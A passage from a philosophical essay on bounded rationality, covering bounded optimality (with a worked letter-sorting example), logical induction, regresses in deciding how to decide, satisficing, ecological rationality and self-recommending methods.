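In the proof, Bea estimates only a little more than 0.2 in every round, so she never overestimates. She has to test a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9, because that is more than her estimate. But the players coordinate so that she tests it only when Ann also defects. It then earns only 0.2, so its record falls without limit. Promises protect an agent from many kinds of biased testing, but not from an opponent whose behaviour depends on when the agent tests. The theorem is therefore better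 evidence that cooperation is compatible with this kind of rationality than that BRIAs would actually cooperate.

### Agents with a fixed amount of computation

Both theories give guarantees only in the long run. An agent could choose at random for the first trillion rounds and still be a BRIA, and a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices are changed on finitely many days. The auction does better than the criterion requires, since the limit on its overestimation holds from the start. But we can't tell from this limit how soon a good hypothesis will begin to win.

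Oesterheld and colleagues are frank about this. One might hope for a theory that explains how to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation, such as ten hours on a particular computer, on any given problem. They write that "such a theory cannot exist". They don't prove this in general, but it fits the case of the machine with 100 steps, which can't find its best program by R's method. (For a particular machine and a particular set of problems, some program may still be the best one, and theories of bounded optimality concern such programs.)

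A bounded rational inductive agent (BRIA) only has to learn to bet sensibly on the digits of π. In the repeated bet, the 10^100th digit falls between the digits she bets on in rounds 332 and 333, and by then she may have tested very few hypotheses. If someone offers her the bet on that digit only once, either choice is consistent with being a BRIA.

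## Judging the agent's design instead of its decisions

The machine with 100 steps per prediction can't search its 1,000 programs, but at least one of them scores as high as any other for a given set of problems and scoring rule. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) proposed that people who build artificial agents should aim for such a program. They call an agent that runs one *bounded optimal*.

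### The best program for a machine

Let L_M be the set of programs that a machine M can run. Each program l makes the machine respond in some way to every sequence of observations, and Agent(l, M) stands for this whole pattern of behaviour, including any delays. In an environment E, the behaviour leads to a certain history of the world, and the designer's utility function gives that history a score, V(Agent(l, M), E). If she is unsure which environment the agent will meet, V is the average score over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. A bounded-optimal program is

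l_opt = the l in L_M with the highest V(Agent(l, M), E).

If the program is still computing when it should act, the machine does nothing while the world keeps changing. The score therefore already reflects the effects of computing time.

Here the search space S is L_M, which is finite and so has a best member. Bounded optimality never requires anything that the machine can't do. It keeps the ranking of S that the search rule R relies on, but it doesn't require the agent to search.

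Russell and Subramanian contrast this with three older ideals. *Perfect rationality* requires the behaviour with the highest V of all possible behaviours, whether or not any program can produce it. In tournament chess, this means always playing the best move within the time limit, which no personal computer can do. *Calculative rationality* requires only that the agent eventually return the action that was best when it started thinking. A program that searches chess to the end does this, but it may take 10^50 times too long and so lose on time.

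The third ideal comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1971 defined *type II rationality* as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian take him to mean that, for each decision, the agent performs whichever computations lead to the best result after subtracting those costs, though they allow that he may have meant something closer to their own idea. This ideal may be no easier to meet than perfect rationality, because choosing the right computations can be harder than solving the original problem.

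Good's point about the time and effort that thinking takes is still important. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, separates the value of knowing more about a problem from the disadvantages of finding it out, such as the delay while a doctor waits for a computer's diagnosis. If the delay does enough harm, a rough method is better than a complete analysis. Horvitz thought this could "convert the strictest formalists into admirers of heuristics". Bounded optimality applies the same reasoning to the whole program instead of to each decision.

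Moving from actions to programs can also change which behaviour is best. If two players without limits play a prisoner's dilemma for a fixed number of rounds, defection is the only equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that two simple machines can mostly cooperate in equilibrium if each has fewer internal states than some exponential function of the number of rounds.

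### Sorting letters against the clock

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and drops the letter into a bin. It has to act when the next letter arrives, and it isn't told in advance when that will be.

Suppose the machine has three reading methods. Method A takes 1 second and is right 60% of the time, B takes 3 seconds and is right 80% of the time, and C takes 6 seconds and is right 95% of the time. The next letter arrives after 2, 5 or 8 seconds, with equal probability. The machine can run several methods in turn, and a later result replaces an earlier one.

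| Program | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 8 seconds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| B | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.533 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.317 |
| A, then C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.717 |
| A, then B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.733 |

Adding C after A and B makes no difference, because C wouldn't finish until the tenth second. So "A, then B" is bounded optimal among programs that run these methods in a fixed order.

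A critic who judged each letter separately might disagree. When the gap turns out to be 8 seconds, the machine would have done better to start with C. If it knew every gap in advance, it could use A for the short ones, B for the middle ones and C for the long ones, and average 0.783. Type II rationality, as Russell and Subramanian read it, sets an even higher standard. Given 8 seconds, the machine should run whichever method will read this particular letter correctly. If the methods make their mistakes independently, at least one of them is right about 99.6% of letters, but the machine would have to know what is written on the letter to pick the right one. No program available to the machine could avoid either shortfall, so neither counts against it under bounded optimality.

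Which program is better depends on the environment. "A, then C" gains 0.15 over "A, then B" when the gap is 8 seconds and loses 0.20 when it is 5, so it is better if 8-second gaps occur more than 4/3 times as often as 5-second gaps. The designer has to find out herself how often each gap occurs.

### Finding the program

With three methods, anyone can work out the answer by hand. Russell and Subramanian also simulated a sorter that could choose from 40 neural networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. They prove that some optimal program runs its methods in order of increasing accuracy, so a designer only has to choose which methods to include. That still leaves 2^40 programs, or about a trillion, but a technique that builds the best program from shorter ones needs only on the order of a million steps. Both the best program and the best single network scored highest at about six letters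 a minute. At that rate, the program scored about 7% higher than the network with the same computing power.

The designer doesn't need exact figures. Suppose she learns the methods from examples, each method is within 0.02 of the most accurate one with the same running time, and each estimate of accuracy is off by at most 0.01. Her program then falls short of the best one by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01, or 0.04.

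These results cover only programs that run ready-made methods in a fixed order. For chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, L_M contains about 2^67,108,864 programs, a number with more than 20 million digits. At least one must perform best under tournament conditions, but Russell and Subramanian do not say which.

Bounded optimality is therefore a standard for judging the sorter and a guide for its designer. For the chess computer, it may be only a standard, which nobody can use as a guide. Magda was in the same position when her norm was to use whichever way of thinking wins most often in a minute.

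*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) measures the work of running a program separately from its *acquisition depth*, which is the least work needed to obtain a program with the required abilities, given only a short description. In Sunehag's example of a program that takes little work to run, each bit in a row is replaced at every step by the sum of itself and its right-hand neighbour, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Working out one bit after 1,024 steps by following the rule takes 524,800 updates. But after 2 steps, a bit is the sum of its own starting value and that of the bit two places to the right, because the one in between is added twice and cancels. Repeating the argument shows that after 1,024 steps it is the sum of its own starting value and that of the bit 1,024 places to the right. A very short program can therefore scan along the row and do one addition. Someone had to discover this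 shortcut and prove that it works, and the program's running time doesn't measure how hard that was.

Sunehag also describes a search that always finds the best routine up to a given length for a finite list of practice tasks. It alternates between running each candidate and running a slow method that is sure to finish, so even a candidate that never halts takes a finite amount of work. Routines of up to 100 bits give about 2.5 × 10^30 candidates, so this is another search that is well defined but that nobody could carry out. The routine that wins on the practice tasks may also do badly on new ones.

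### Allowing for a faster machine

Computer scientists had dealt with a similar problem before. They rarely know the fastest possible program for sorting a list, but they know which programs are within a constant factor of the fastest on long lists. Russell and Subramanian borrow this idea. A program l is *asymptotically bounded optimal* if there is a constant k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, l on a machine k times faster does at least as well as any program does on the original machine. In symbols,

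V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

for every program l′ and every n above some threshold. Here n measures the complexity of an environment, V* is a program's worst score in environments of that complexity, and kM is the faster machine.

With the extra speed, a designer can build a good program without knowing when the deadlines will fall. The designer solves a series of easier problems with known deadlines, each deadline twice as long as the last, and runs the solutions one after another. When the deadline is known, the best program is the most accurate single method that finishes in time. For the letter sorter, with deadlines of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, the solutions are to do nothing, then run A, A again, B and C. On a machine four times faster, the two runs of A finish after 0.25 and 0.5 seconds, B after 1.25 and C after 2.75. The sorter then scores 0.80 on the shortest gaps and 0.95 on the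 others, for an average of 0.90, compared with 0.733 for "A, then B" on the original machine.

A factor of four is always enough if each solution is exactly optimal for its own deadline. Suppose a rival program gets its result at time t. The first deadline in the series that is at least t is less than 2t. That deadline and all the earlier ones add up to less than twice as much again, or 4t. A machine with four times the speed therefore gets through all of their solutions before t, including one at least as good as the rival's. (If there is no signal when time runs out and each second simply has a price, the program also needs to know how good a result has to be before it stops.)

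Such a program can be built, and Russell and Subramanian tested one on the simulated sorter, where it did better than the best program on the slower machine at every rate of arrival. But the designer still has the slower machine, so the theorem guarantees her only the score that the best program would get at a quarter of that machine's speed, which is 0.40. The combined program ties with "A, then B" here if a result that arrives exactly at the deadline counts, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the tie.

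The definition can also favour the wrong design. C on its own is the worst program in the table, but on a machine three times faster it takes 2 seconds and scores 0.95 on every letter, so it passes the test with k = 3. A on its own scores almost twice as much as C at the actual speed, but it never gets above 0.60 on any machine, so it fails for every k. Ignoring constant factors makes sense for comparing designs as problems grow, but it is a poor way to choose a program for a machine already in the sorting office. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that passes the test unless k were enormous, but it can be, as with the factor of 2^100 in Levin's search.

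### Deciding how to decide

An agent who tries to pick the best way of deciding faces a regress, because choosing how to choose also takes effort. Critics of act-utilitarianism raised this regress. Lin (2014) points out that people do stop somewhere in daily life, and that the problem is to explain why stopping is rational.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asks whether economists can consistently describe someone with limited abilities as choosing the best procedure. In his example, a man can take $100 or take a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. He knows this rule but not what the prize is worth. An economist predicting his choice should include trying to compute the answer among his options. The man may be unsure how hard the computation would be, so the model also has to include that uncertainty and ways of reducing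 it, such as buying a book of algorithms. Those methods raise further uncertainties.

Lipman asks whether this process ever reaches a set of options that includes every way of resolving the man's uncertainty about those same options. In general, the finite levels 1, 2, 3 and so on aren't enough, because a procedure that does one computation from each level in turn, for ever, doesn't belong to any of them. But Lipman proves that the process does reach such a set if the modeller continues past all the finite levels into the transfinite ones.

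The proof needs a limit on how much of his uncertainty the man can learn about from a single computation. Without that limit, there would be a computation for every yes-or-no question about the possible states of the world. Ten states allow 2^10 = 1,024 such questions, and even with infinitely many states there are more questions than states, so the states couldn't describe his uncertainty about all the procedures. This is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, from which Putnam's derives. Lipman's limit can be a very large infinite number, so it doesn't exclude much.

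Only the modeller climbs these levels. In the completed model, the man by assumption takes the option that seems best to him. Lipman's result therefore shows that economists are not being inconsistent, but it provides very little basis for judging whether the man has chosen well. If he is convinced for no good reason that the number is prime, he takes the $100 and counts as having chosen optimally.

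Herbert Simon argued that a rational person need not optimise. In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin (2000) thinks that Simon's complaint about the resources an agent uses up in optimising supports a stronger conclusion, that optimising is sometimes irrational. He means this to count against theorists who describe people as optimising, as well as against people who try to do it. His argument uses a simplified version of a model he published with Bernard Walliser in 1988, and he admits that the result is sensitive to the model's assumptions.

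Suppose a firm's rule of thumb for pricing earns it 100, and a study of demand would raise that to 108 but cost 10. The rule of thumb is better, by 100 to 98. But suppose working this out costs 3. A firm that makes the comparison and then uses the rule of thumb ends up with 97, while a firm that uses the rule without comparing gets 100. Working out whether to make the comparison would also cost something.

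Bounded optimality handles this case easily because it treats "Use the rule of thumb and don't ask" as a program, which scores 100, the highest of those described. There is no regress, because a program that deliberates about how to deliberate is also a member of L_M, and its score already reflects the time it spends. An agent stopped thinking at a sensible point if no program that stopped elsewhere would have scored higher.

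This explains what good stopping is, but it doesn't help the firm recognise it. Holly Smith's ladder of precepts has the same weakness for an agent who is unsure at every level.

The designer also faces a regress, because she has to decide how long to look for a better program. Her position is usually easier than the agent's, since one design serves for many decisions. In the example, a letter arrives every 5 seconds on average, or 17,280 a day. Replacing A with "A, then B" gets about 2,300 more of them into the right bin every day, which would quickly justify a week's work. She can't prove that a week was the best amount of time to spend, and at some point she has to stop, but a mistake about when to stop matters much less when the program will sort millions of letters.

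### People as well-designed agents

Psychologists have documented many ways in which people depart from probability theory and expected utility. An essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, suggests that these departures may come from comparing people to the wrong standard. A decision to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is useless if it takes more than a few seconds. The essay recommends bounded optimality as a better standard for real agents, including people. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have developed this idea into *resource-rational analysis*, a method in which researchers explain a habit of thought by asking whether it makes good use of limited time and mental effort.

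A psychologist has to work out what the machine is from its behaviour, whereas a designer already knows the machine and looks for the program. *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) defends one way for psychologists to do this. The researcher starts with a model of someone who does the task perfectly and looks for where real people do worse. She uses these errors to identify a constraint, such as limited memory, and works out the best anyone could do under it. Then she compares people with the new model and repeats the process.

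Fleig-Goldstein asks why she should begin with so few constraints when everybody knows that people have many. The reason is that evidence can establish that people have at least certain constraints, but it can only refute the claim that they have no others. If people have limited memories, a hard enough task will eventually reveal it, but no amount of good performance can prove that they don't, since the next task might be the one that defeats them. The claim that people have no further constraints is like the claim that all ravens are black, which one white raven refutes but no number of black ones proves.

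Suppose a researcher assumes a constraint before she has evidence for it. If the constraint doesn't exist and she never gives it up, she will always be wrong. If she would give it up after the agent performs well enough, she might be right at first, drop the constraint during a long run of easy tasks, and then have to adopt it again. A researcher who adds constraints only when the agent's errors require them never has to abandon the truth once she has reached it.

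This is a good argument for testing the models in that order, although it shows only that she will eventually find the right one. It gives much less support to the claim that people are rational. Fleig-Goldstein counts anything in a person's psychology that worsens performance on a task as a constraint, so by definition every agent does the best it can under its constraints. One constraint in the paper's own example is that people draw too few samples from memory given the energy they have available, which most people would call a mistake.

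A letter sorter that runs only A scores 0.60 when it could score 0.733, so it has a bad program by Russell and Subramanian's definition. But if "it runs only one method per letter" counts as a constraint, A is the best of the three methods and the machine is making optimal use of what it has. We can use bounded optimality to criticise a design only if we settle which constraints belong to the machine before looking at how well the program does. Engineers' specifications settle this for a computer. It is much less clear for a person, because a bad habit she could unlearn in a week can produce the same errors as a fixed limit on her memory.

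### Agents whose computing takes place in the world

Russell and Subramanian's machine is separate from its environment. It has its own processor and memory, and the environment affects it only through observations and deadlines. Recent work has tried two ways of modeling the agent's computing as part of the environment.

One approach is to give an agent a single objective with budgets for observing, acting, computing and remembering, so that it has to trade one against another. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes this to make explicit the tradeoffs that already affect working systems, such as when to think and how much energy to spend on a slightly better prediction.

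Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object in *The World Is Bigger!* that limits of this kind can be arbitrary, and would rather derive them from the fact that the agent is part of the world. They illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of it can be an agent, with some cells for input, some for memory and some for output. Such an agent has a finite memory in an infinite world, and there are always patterns of behaviour that it can't produce, even without an added rule that it gets only 100 steps.

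They then give the agent a goal called *interactivity*. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future inputs and outputs, minus the length of the shortest program that does so when given the agent's past. The result is high when the future is complicated but the past makes it predictable. Even for a finite agent, calculating this exactly takes more resources than the agent has, so once again the agent can't evaluate the ideal. Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with a quantity the agent can estimate, which is the prediction error it would make if it stopped learning now, minus the error it makes if it keeps learning.

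They prove that an agent pursuing this goal is limited by its capacity and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. The goal practically guarantees the second result, because the two errors are the same once an agent stops learning, which makes its score zero. It doesn't follow that a letter sorter should keep learning forever when the handwriting and the gaps between letters never change. Russell and Subramanian expected something similar for a more general reason, because they thought that an agent whose program is too small to hold one lasting solution would have to plan for the short term and rewrite the program as it went out of date.

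Lewandowski and colleagues also tested the goal on neural networks that observed only their own actions. The usual nonlinear deep networks soon stopped producing behaviour with any predictable structure, and their scores collapsed. Deep linear networks, which can represent far fewer functions, kept their scores up and improved with more layers. The nonlinear networks could have represented behaviour like that of the linear ones, but their training didn't lead them to it. A learning method can therefore fail to find a machine's best program even when that program is well within the machine's capacity.

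## Norms that do not begin from an optimum

Bounded optimality doesn't require the agent to search, but it still defines a good design as the best program the machine could run. Nostalgebraist's other option was a theory that derives its advice in some other way. He returned to this option in a later post, *embedded self justification or something like that*, which opens with a parable.

In nostalgebraist's example, an agent spends much of its time on a computation that takes about N^n steps. It stops work to look for a faster method and almost immediately finds one that takes about N^(n−1). If N is 1,000 and n is 3, this reduces a billion steps to a million. Encouraged, the agent designs a procedure for deciding when to look for faster methods, then a procedure for improving that one. Several levels later, it has not moved for a very long time, and a dumb, fast predator eats it. At each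 stage, nostalgebraist asks whether the agent could have anticipated the result and acted on that knowledge.

One commenter thought the first investment was easy to justify, because the time saved eventually exceeds the time spent. If the agent used ten billion steps to find the new method, it breaks even by the 11th use. But this justifies only a search that has already succeeded. Before searching, the agent doesn't know whether a faster method exists or how long it would take to find, so it needs some way of guessing.

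### The last level of checking

Nostalgebraist divides what an agent knows and does into an interior, which it has tested against alternatives, and a boundary, which it hasn't. A firm might review its projects and also review how it reviews them. If it never examines the second kind of review, that review belongs to its boundary. Every limited agent has a boundary, since each level of checking uses resources. Any explanation of why the agent spent a second as it did eventually relies on the boundary, the part of itself it has examined least. He asks whether there is any knowledge about how to do all of this well that is "still small enough to fit inside the agent on which it passes judgment".

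A commenter on the post distinguished two kinds of boundary. *Floors* are foundations, such as the axioms of mathematics or the rules of Bayesian updating. *Ceilings* are the fast heuristics that an agent relies on once it stops thinking about what to think about. In AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, the floor is the model of the game that lets it search ahead, and the ceilings are the neural networks that suggest moves and evaluate positions. Changing a floor is risky because everything built on it may shift. Ceilings are much safer to change, and AlphaGo could easily adjust its networks after seeing how its searches turned out.

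The meanings of the terms soon shifted. Another reader took the ceiling to be AlphaGo's built-in rule for updating its networks, and the floor to be the networks themselves. The first commenter then suggested that a floor is whatever happens in a very short time and a ceiling is the entire process, but admitted that this could apply to anything. The original meanings are more useful, and nostalgebraist adopted them. He replied that any agent with limited resources will have ceilings, so an account of rationality for embedded agents needs a "theory of having good ceilings".

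His reason is that checking snap judgements afterwards creates a backlog. Suppose Magda, the chess player, makes 60 snap judgements per game about which moves to ignore, and needs four minutes to check whether each was sensible. Each game then creates four hours of checking, so at three games a day she would have 12 hours of checking daily and never catch up. A stronger player might be able to justify Magda's judgements, but she couldn't do so herself. To avoid this, nostalgebraist wants the theory of one-second decisions to be simple enough to turn into guidance that also takes about a second. Speed would then be a requirement of the theory instead of something engineers add later. He expects that for such a theory "an impractically slow but working version" would be a contradiction in terms.

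Logical induction is a good example of what he doesn't want. The commenter called it an "uppermost ceiling" because it keeps track of which heuristics are useful and needs no further level to check how it does so. They also conceded that it is far too slow for a real agent, and that the predator would eat an agent that used it.

Nostalgebraist is right that the rule has to be fast, but the backlog only builds up if every use of a heuristic needs its own justification. Magda could spend 80 minutes one evening checking 20 of her snap judgements. If 18 turn out to be sensible, she has some reason to trust the heuristic next time without checking it again. So a rule can be fast even if the evidence for it takes a long time to collect. But she can't tell in a second whether today's position resembles the ones she checked. She also chose the 20 judgements, and decided that 20 was enough, without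 checking those choices, so sampling reduces what she leaves unchecked but doesn't eliminate it.

Other replies tried to remove the boundary. One suggested that the procedures would look much the same after a few levels, so the third level could improve both the second level and itself. Another proposed a robot that thinks for an hour, which is part of the robot's boundary, and then runs the best program it has come up with. That program might just be its old one plus a crude habit of running about at random to avoid predators.

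A third commenter compared the levels to how engineers tune learning programs. They use one program to choose the settings of another, but hardly anyone tunes the program that does the choosing. If each level tries ten versions of the level below, three levels take 1,000 runs and six take a million, while the improvements usually get smaller. The commenter accepted that this last pattern has been observed but not proved.

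The most precise reply was that a fixed "core" learns to use a computer attached to it, and that regret bounds should justify the core. Such a bound would be relative to the patterns the core can represent, much as Hedge's bound is relative to its experts. It would justify the core to someone who already thought those patterns were worth looking for.

Nostalgebraist accepted that decisions about how many levels to use are "inevitably pragmatic", and thought this threatened the embedded agency programme. He reasoned that a proposed AI system as powerful as the people assessing it can assess itself in any way they can, so any assessment it can't make is also beyond them. This holds if both have the same amount of time. But the designers may have months to study a rule that the system has to apply in a second, just as the depot had all night to choose a program for its driver.

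### Good enough

In 1955 Herbert Simon called for an account of rational behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacity that organisms have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he introduced the term "bounded rationality" as shorthand for his case against the economists' model of a person who knows every option, foresees every consequence and can solve whatever optimisation problem results.

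Herbert Simon's best-known norm is *satisficing*. The agent sets an aspiration level, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches it. She lowers the level if acceptable options are hard to find and raises it if they are easy to find.

Suppose Nadia is looking for a flat. Each flat she views is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100 for her, and the time and trouble of each viewing subtract 2 points.

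| Lowest score she accepts | Average number of viewings | Average score of the flat she takes | Score minus cost of viewings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 75 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |
| 99 | 100 | 99.5 | −100.5 |

Nadia can follow any of these rules, and all but the last turn out fairly well. If she insisted on the best flat in the city, she would still be searching after everyone else had found a flat. The ideal level is 80, but to work that out she would have to know how the scores are distributed. Simon's rule doesn't require this. If she starts at 99 and lowers her level whenever a week of viewings turns up no flat that meets it, she will soon reach a level that flats meet quite often.

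In the 1990s the philosopher David Schmidtz defended satisficing as a rule for when to stop searching, rather than for choosing between known options. If Nadia is offered two flats at the same rent, it makes no sense to take the worse one just because it is good enough. But she usually doesn't know what more viewings would turn up, and settling for a good enough flat leaves her more time for other things she cares about, such as her job or her children.

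This is a convincing defence of what Nadia does, but it justifies satisficing about flats by how well her life goes as a whole. Presumably she wants her life to go as well as possible, so the defence still relies on an optimum, for her whole life rather than for her choice of flat.

### Judging the deliberation

Simon also had a more general idea, *procedural rationality*. He held that behaviour is procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation", whatever that behaviour turns out to be. Thorstad illustrates why procedures matter with a question from Abelard Podgorski about how long people may take to change their minds when new evidence arrives. Many theories of rational belief allow no time at all. Theorists could allow some, but to know how much, they would first have to ask how a person should think the evidence over, and then how long that takes.

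The move from judging beliefs to judging procedures can be understood in two ways. Suppose Magda follows a sensible one-minute routine, misses the winning rook sacrifice, and concludes that exchanging queens is best. On the indirect reading, her belief is rational because the routine that produced it was. On the direct reading, the routine and the belief must be judged separately, and the belief might still be irrational. Thorstad adopts the direct reading because it commits him to less. He still thinks it would be misleading to criticise the belief without mentioning that she could have avoided it only by thinking wastefully. He calls the project of showing that many apparent irrationalities arise like this *vindicatory epistemology*.

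A procedural norm can also handle the remote digit of π. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes *apparent possibility*, on which an event counts as possible for an agent until she has determined that it is inconsistent with her information. Someone who hasn't computed the digit can then treat both 0 and 1 as possible and give each a probability of one half, because her probabilities depend only on what she has worked out.

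That is a large improvement on logical omniscience, but an agent who never works anything out would also satisfy it, even if she treated 2 + 2 = 5 as possible for the rest of her life. The norm has to be paired with a second norm that specifies how much working out to do, and "appropriate deliberation" only names that requirement.

### Rules that fit their surroundings

Simon compared human rationality to a pair of scissors, with the agent's own limits as one blade and the structure of her environment as the other. Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists have concentrated on the environment. On their theory of *ecological rationality*, a heuristic can be judged only by how well it suits the environment where people use it.

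One of Gigerenzer's heuristics is *take-the-best*. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person checks clues in order of reliability and chooses using the first one that distinguishes the cities. Suppose the clues, from most to least reliable, are being a capital, having a top football team, having a university, and lying on a main railway line. If only the first city is a capital and only the second has the other three features, a person using take-the-best picks the first city without considering the rest.

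A more thorough person would give each clue a weight and add up the weights for each city. If the right weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, the first city wins by 8 to 7. Take-the-best always agrees with the sum under these weights, because each weight is larger than all the later ones together. If the right weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first city loses by 4 to 6, and take-the-best gets it wrong. So whether stopping at the first clue is sensible depends on how much the clues vary in importance.

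Ignoring information can even make people more accurate. Suppose someone has to estimate the bias of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If she always estimates one half, her squared error is 0.01. If she uses the share of heads in four tosses, her expected squared error is 0.24/4, or 0.06, because that share varies so much from one set of four tosses to another. Using the share of heads is more accurate only with more than 24 tosses. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, it is much more accurate even with four tosses, with an expected squared error of 0.0225 compared with 0.16 for always estimating one half. Thorstad treats cases where ignoring information improves accuracy as a reason, independent of effort or ability, to use heuristics.

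These rules get their authority from how often they succeed. Thorstad points out that a single success or failure may be luck, so we have to look at a rule's results over many similar problems. A critic would also have to show that a heuristic often fails where people are supposed to use it. Finding a laboratory task on which it does badly is not enough, because every heuristic does badly somewhere.

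This can excuse behaviour that appears to break a basic rule of consistent preference, such as an animal picking food A over B, B over C and C over A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by John McNamara and colleagues in which such choices can get an animal the most food over time, because its present options carry information about what will soon appear or run out.

A rule's record depends heavily on what counts as its environment. "Sacrifice the rook" works perfectly in an environment made up of positions like Magda's, but terribly across the games in a tournament. Someone who defines the environment after seeing the results can make almost any rule look good. Bounded optimality had the same problem with the agent's constraints, and in both cases the remedy is to settle the description first. But the person with an unfamiliar coin doesn't know whether it comes from a box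 of nearly fair coins or a box of badly bent ones. The theory can't advise her until she has an answer, which is often most of what she needed.

### Methods that recommend themselves

An agent with no outside measure of her methods might ask what they imply about themselves. In 1971 David Lewis called an inductive method *immodest* if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate. He thought nobody who wanted accuracy could fully trust a method that failed this test, because following it would mean switching to another. He compared such a method to a consumer magazine that recommends a competing magazine.

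The test has some force, and unlike the others it needs no information about the environment, but it is easy to pass. A forecaster predicting zeros and ones might give a one a probability of 0.9 every time, regardless of what has happened before. By his own probabilities, the expected squared error of always forecasting 0.9 is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.09. Always forecasting 0.5 has an expected error of 0.25, and any forecast other than 0.9 has an expected error above 0.09. So he is immodest, and he still is after a hundred zeros in a row. Someone who always forecasts 0.2 is also immodest, so each forecaster recommends his own method over the other's.

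Immodesty also depends on how one measures error. If the error is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, the first forecaster expects an error of 0.18 from his own forecasts and only 0.1 from always forecasting 1. He should therefore switch to always forecasting 1, although he isn't certain of that outcome. Most people would blame the measure rather than the forecaster, so they need an argument for whichever measure they use before they can apply the test.

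For limited agents the test can also be too strict. Magda believes that a chess engine finds better moves than she does, so her way of choosing moves is modest. She has no reason to give it up, since she can't run the engine in her head. A fairer test would compare her method only with rivals she could use. But to apply that version thoroughly, she would have to estimate the accuracy of every method she could use, which is the search nostalgebraist began with.

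So an agent whose method fails the fairer version of the test has a good reason to look for another, but passing gives her only a very weak reason to keep it. The agents with dogmatic priors in matching pennies, for example, were quite satisfied with their routines. Nostalgebraist seems to have had something like this in mind when he worried about agents with "many internal structures of self-justification" that nobody knows to work as a whole.

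### Actions, policies and agents

Some disagreement about these norms arises because people want advice about different things. Cole Wyeth, who worked with Hutter on failures of embeddedness, divides theories of rationality into three groups. *Action theories* identify the best action for a decision-maker who is separate from the world, as in ordinary expected utility theory. *Policy theories* identify the best policy when others may be able to read it, as in Newcomb's problem. *Agent theories* identify the best agent to build, given that it will be a physical part of the world. He puts embedded agency and bounded optimality in the last group.

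He orders these theories by how much they simplify, from action theories, which simplify the most, to agent theories, which simplify the least. A theory that simplifies less is more realistic but not always more useful. For example, the best possible agent might have a completely different brain from Magda's, and knowing this would not help her choose a move.

Wyeth also proposes three considerations that make a theory of intelligence useful in practice. One is that its arbitrary details shouldn't matter, just as the number of symbols a computer may write on its tape makes no difference to what it can compute. Another is that experience should be able to fill in whatever the theory leaves open. Finally, the theory should have a smooth version that a program can improve by many small adjustments, because nearly all modern machine learning works in this way. (He isn't sure why it has to.)

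Action theories do best by these criteria. Wyeth notes that Markov decision processes, in which what happens next depends only on the present state and action, are much less general than AIXI but have probably been far more useful, because people have found good algorithms for them. He doubts that logical induction has a smooth version. Agent theories do worst, because the best agent in Conway's Game of Life would look nothing like the best agent in our universe, and the best program for one computer may not even run on another.

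These criteria concern whether someone could build something with the theory, which is close to what nostalgebraist wanted, and they don't mention an optimum. Two of the judgments seem too hasty, though. Wyeth rates Solomonoff induction highly because experience soon makes the choice of programming language unimportant, but Neth showed that this can fail for the computable approximations that anyone could run. Counting dependence on the machine as a fault in an agent theory is also odd. The letter sorter's best program depended on how fast its methods ran and how often letters arrived, and a theory that ignored both would have been no use to its designer.

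### Hidden optima

The main objection to all of these norms is that their defenders face a dilemma when they explain why 80 is a good level for Nadia, or why an animal should choose food inconsistently. They can point out that these choices give the highest score or the most food, but then the norm gets its authority from an optimum after all. If they refuse to appeal to an optimum, they seem able to appeal only to custom or to whatever the speaker happens to have in mind.

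The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses arithmetic to illustrate the difference between standards and guides. The standard is Giuseppe Peano's short list of axioms. Nobody would teach the axioms to improve people's arithmetic. The guides are courses, and a good course for children will differ from a good course for adults. But both courses rely on the axioms, since without them there would be no fact about which sums are right.

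So a guide needs a standard, but the standard in this example isn't an optimum over ways of adding. A teacher can compare two courses by counting how many sums the children get right afterwards, without knowing what the best possible course would be. Nadia can likewise learn from friends' experience that people who hold out for a 60 do better than people who settle for a 50. To do this she needs a measure of success, but she doesn't need to know that it peaks at 80. The designer of the 100-step machine could also compare two programs this way without running the other 998.

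This only partly answers the first half of the dilemma. A comparison can show that 60 is better than 50, but it can't show that 60 is good enough, which is the judgment satisficing requires.

### Convention and context

Carr makes the second half of the objection in two ways. She defines a convention as a regularity that helps people coordinate when another would have served equally well, like driving on the left. Thorstad reports that her example is Sinan Dogramaci's *epistemic communism*, the theory that people call beliefs rational or irrational to get one another to use the same reliable rules, so that they can trust what others tell them.

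Convention could enter such a scheme in three places. First, many sets of rules may be equally good at producing true beliefs. Second, people with small memories can keep only some of the rules in a set, and several selections may be equally good. Third, a whole society has to agree on even fewer rules, which again leaves a choice.

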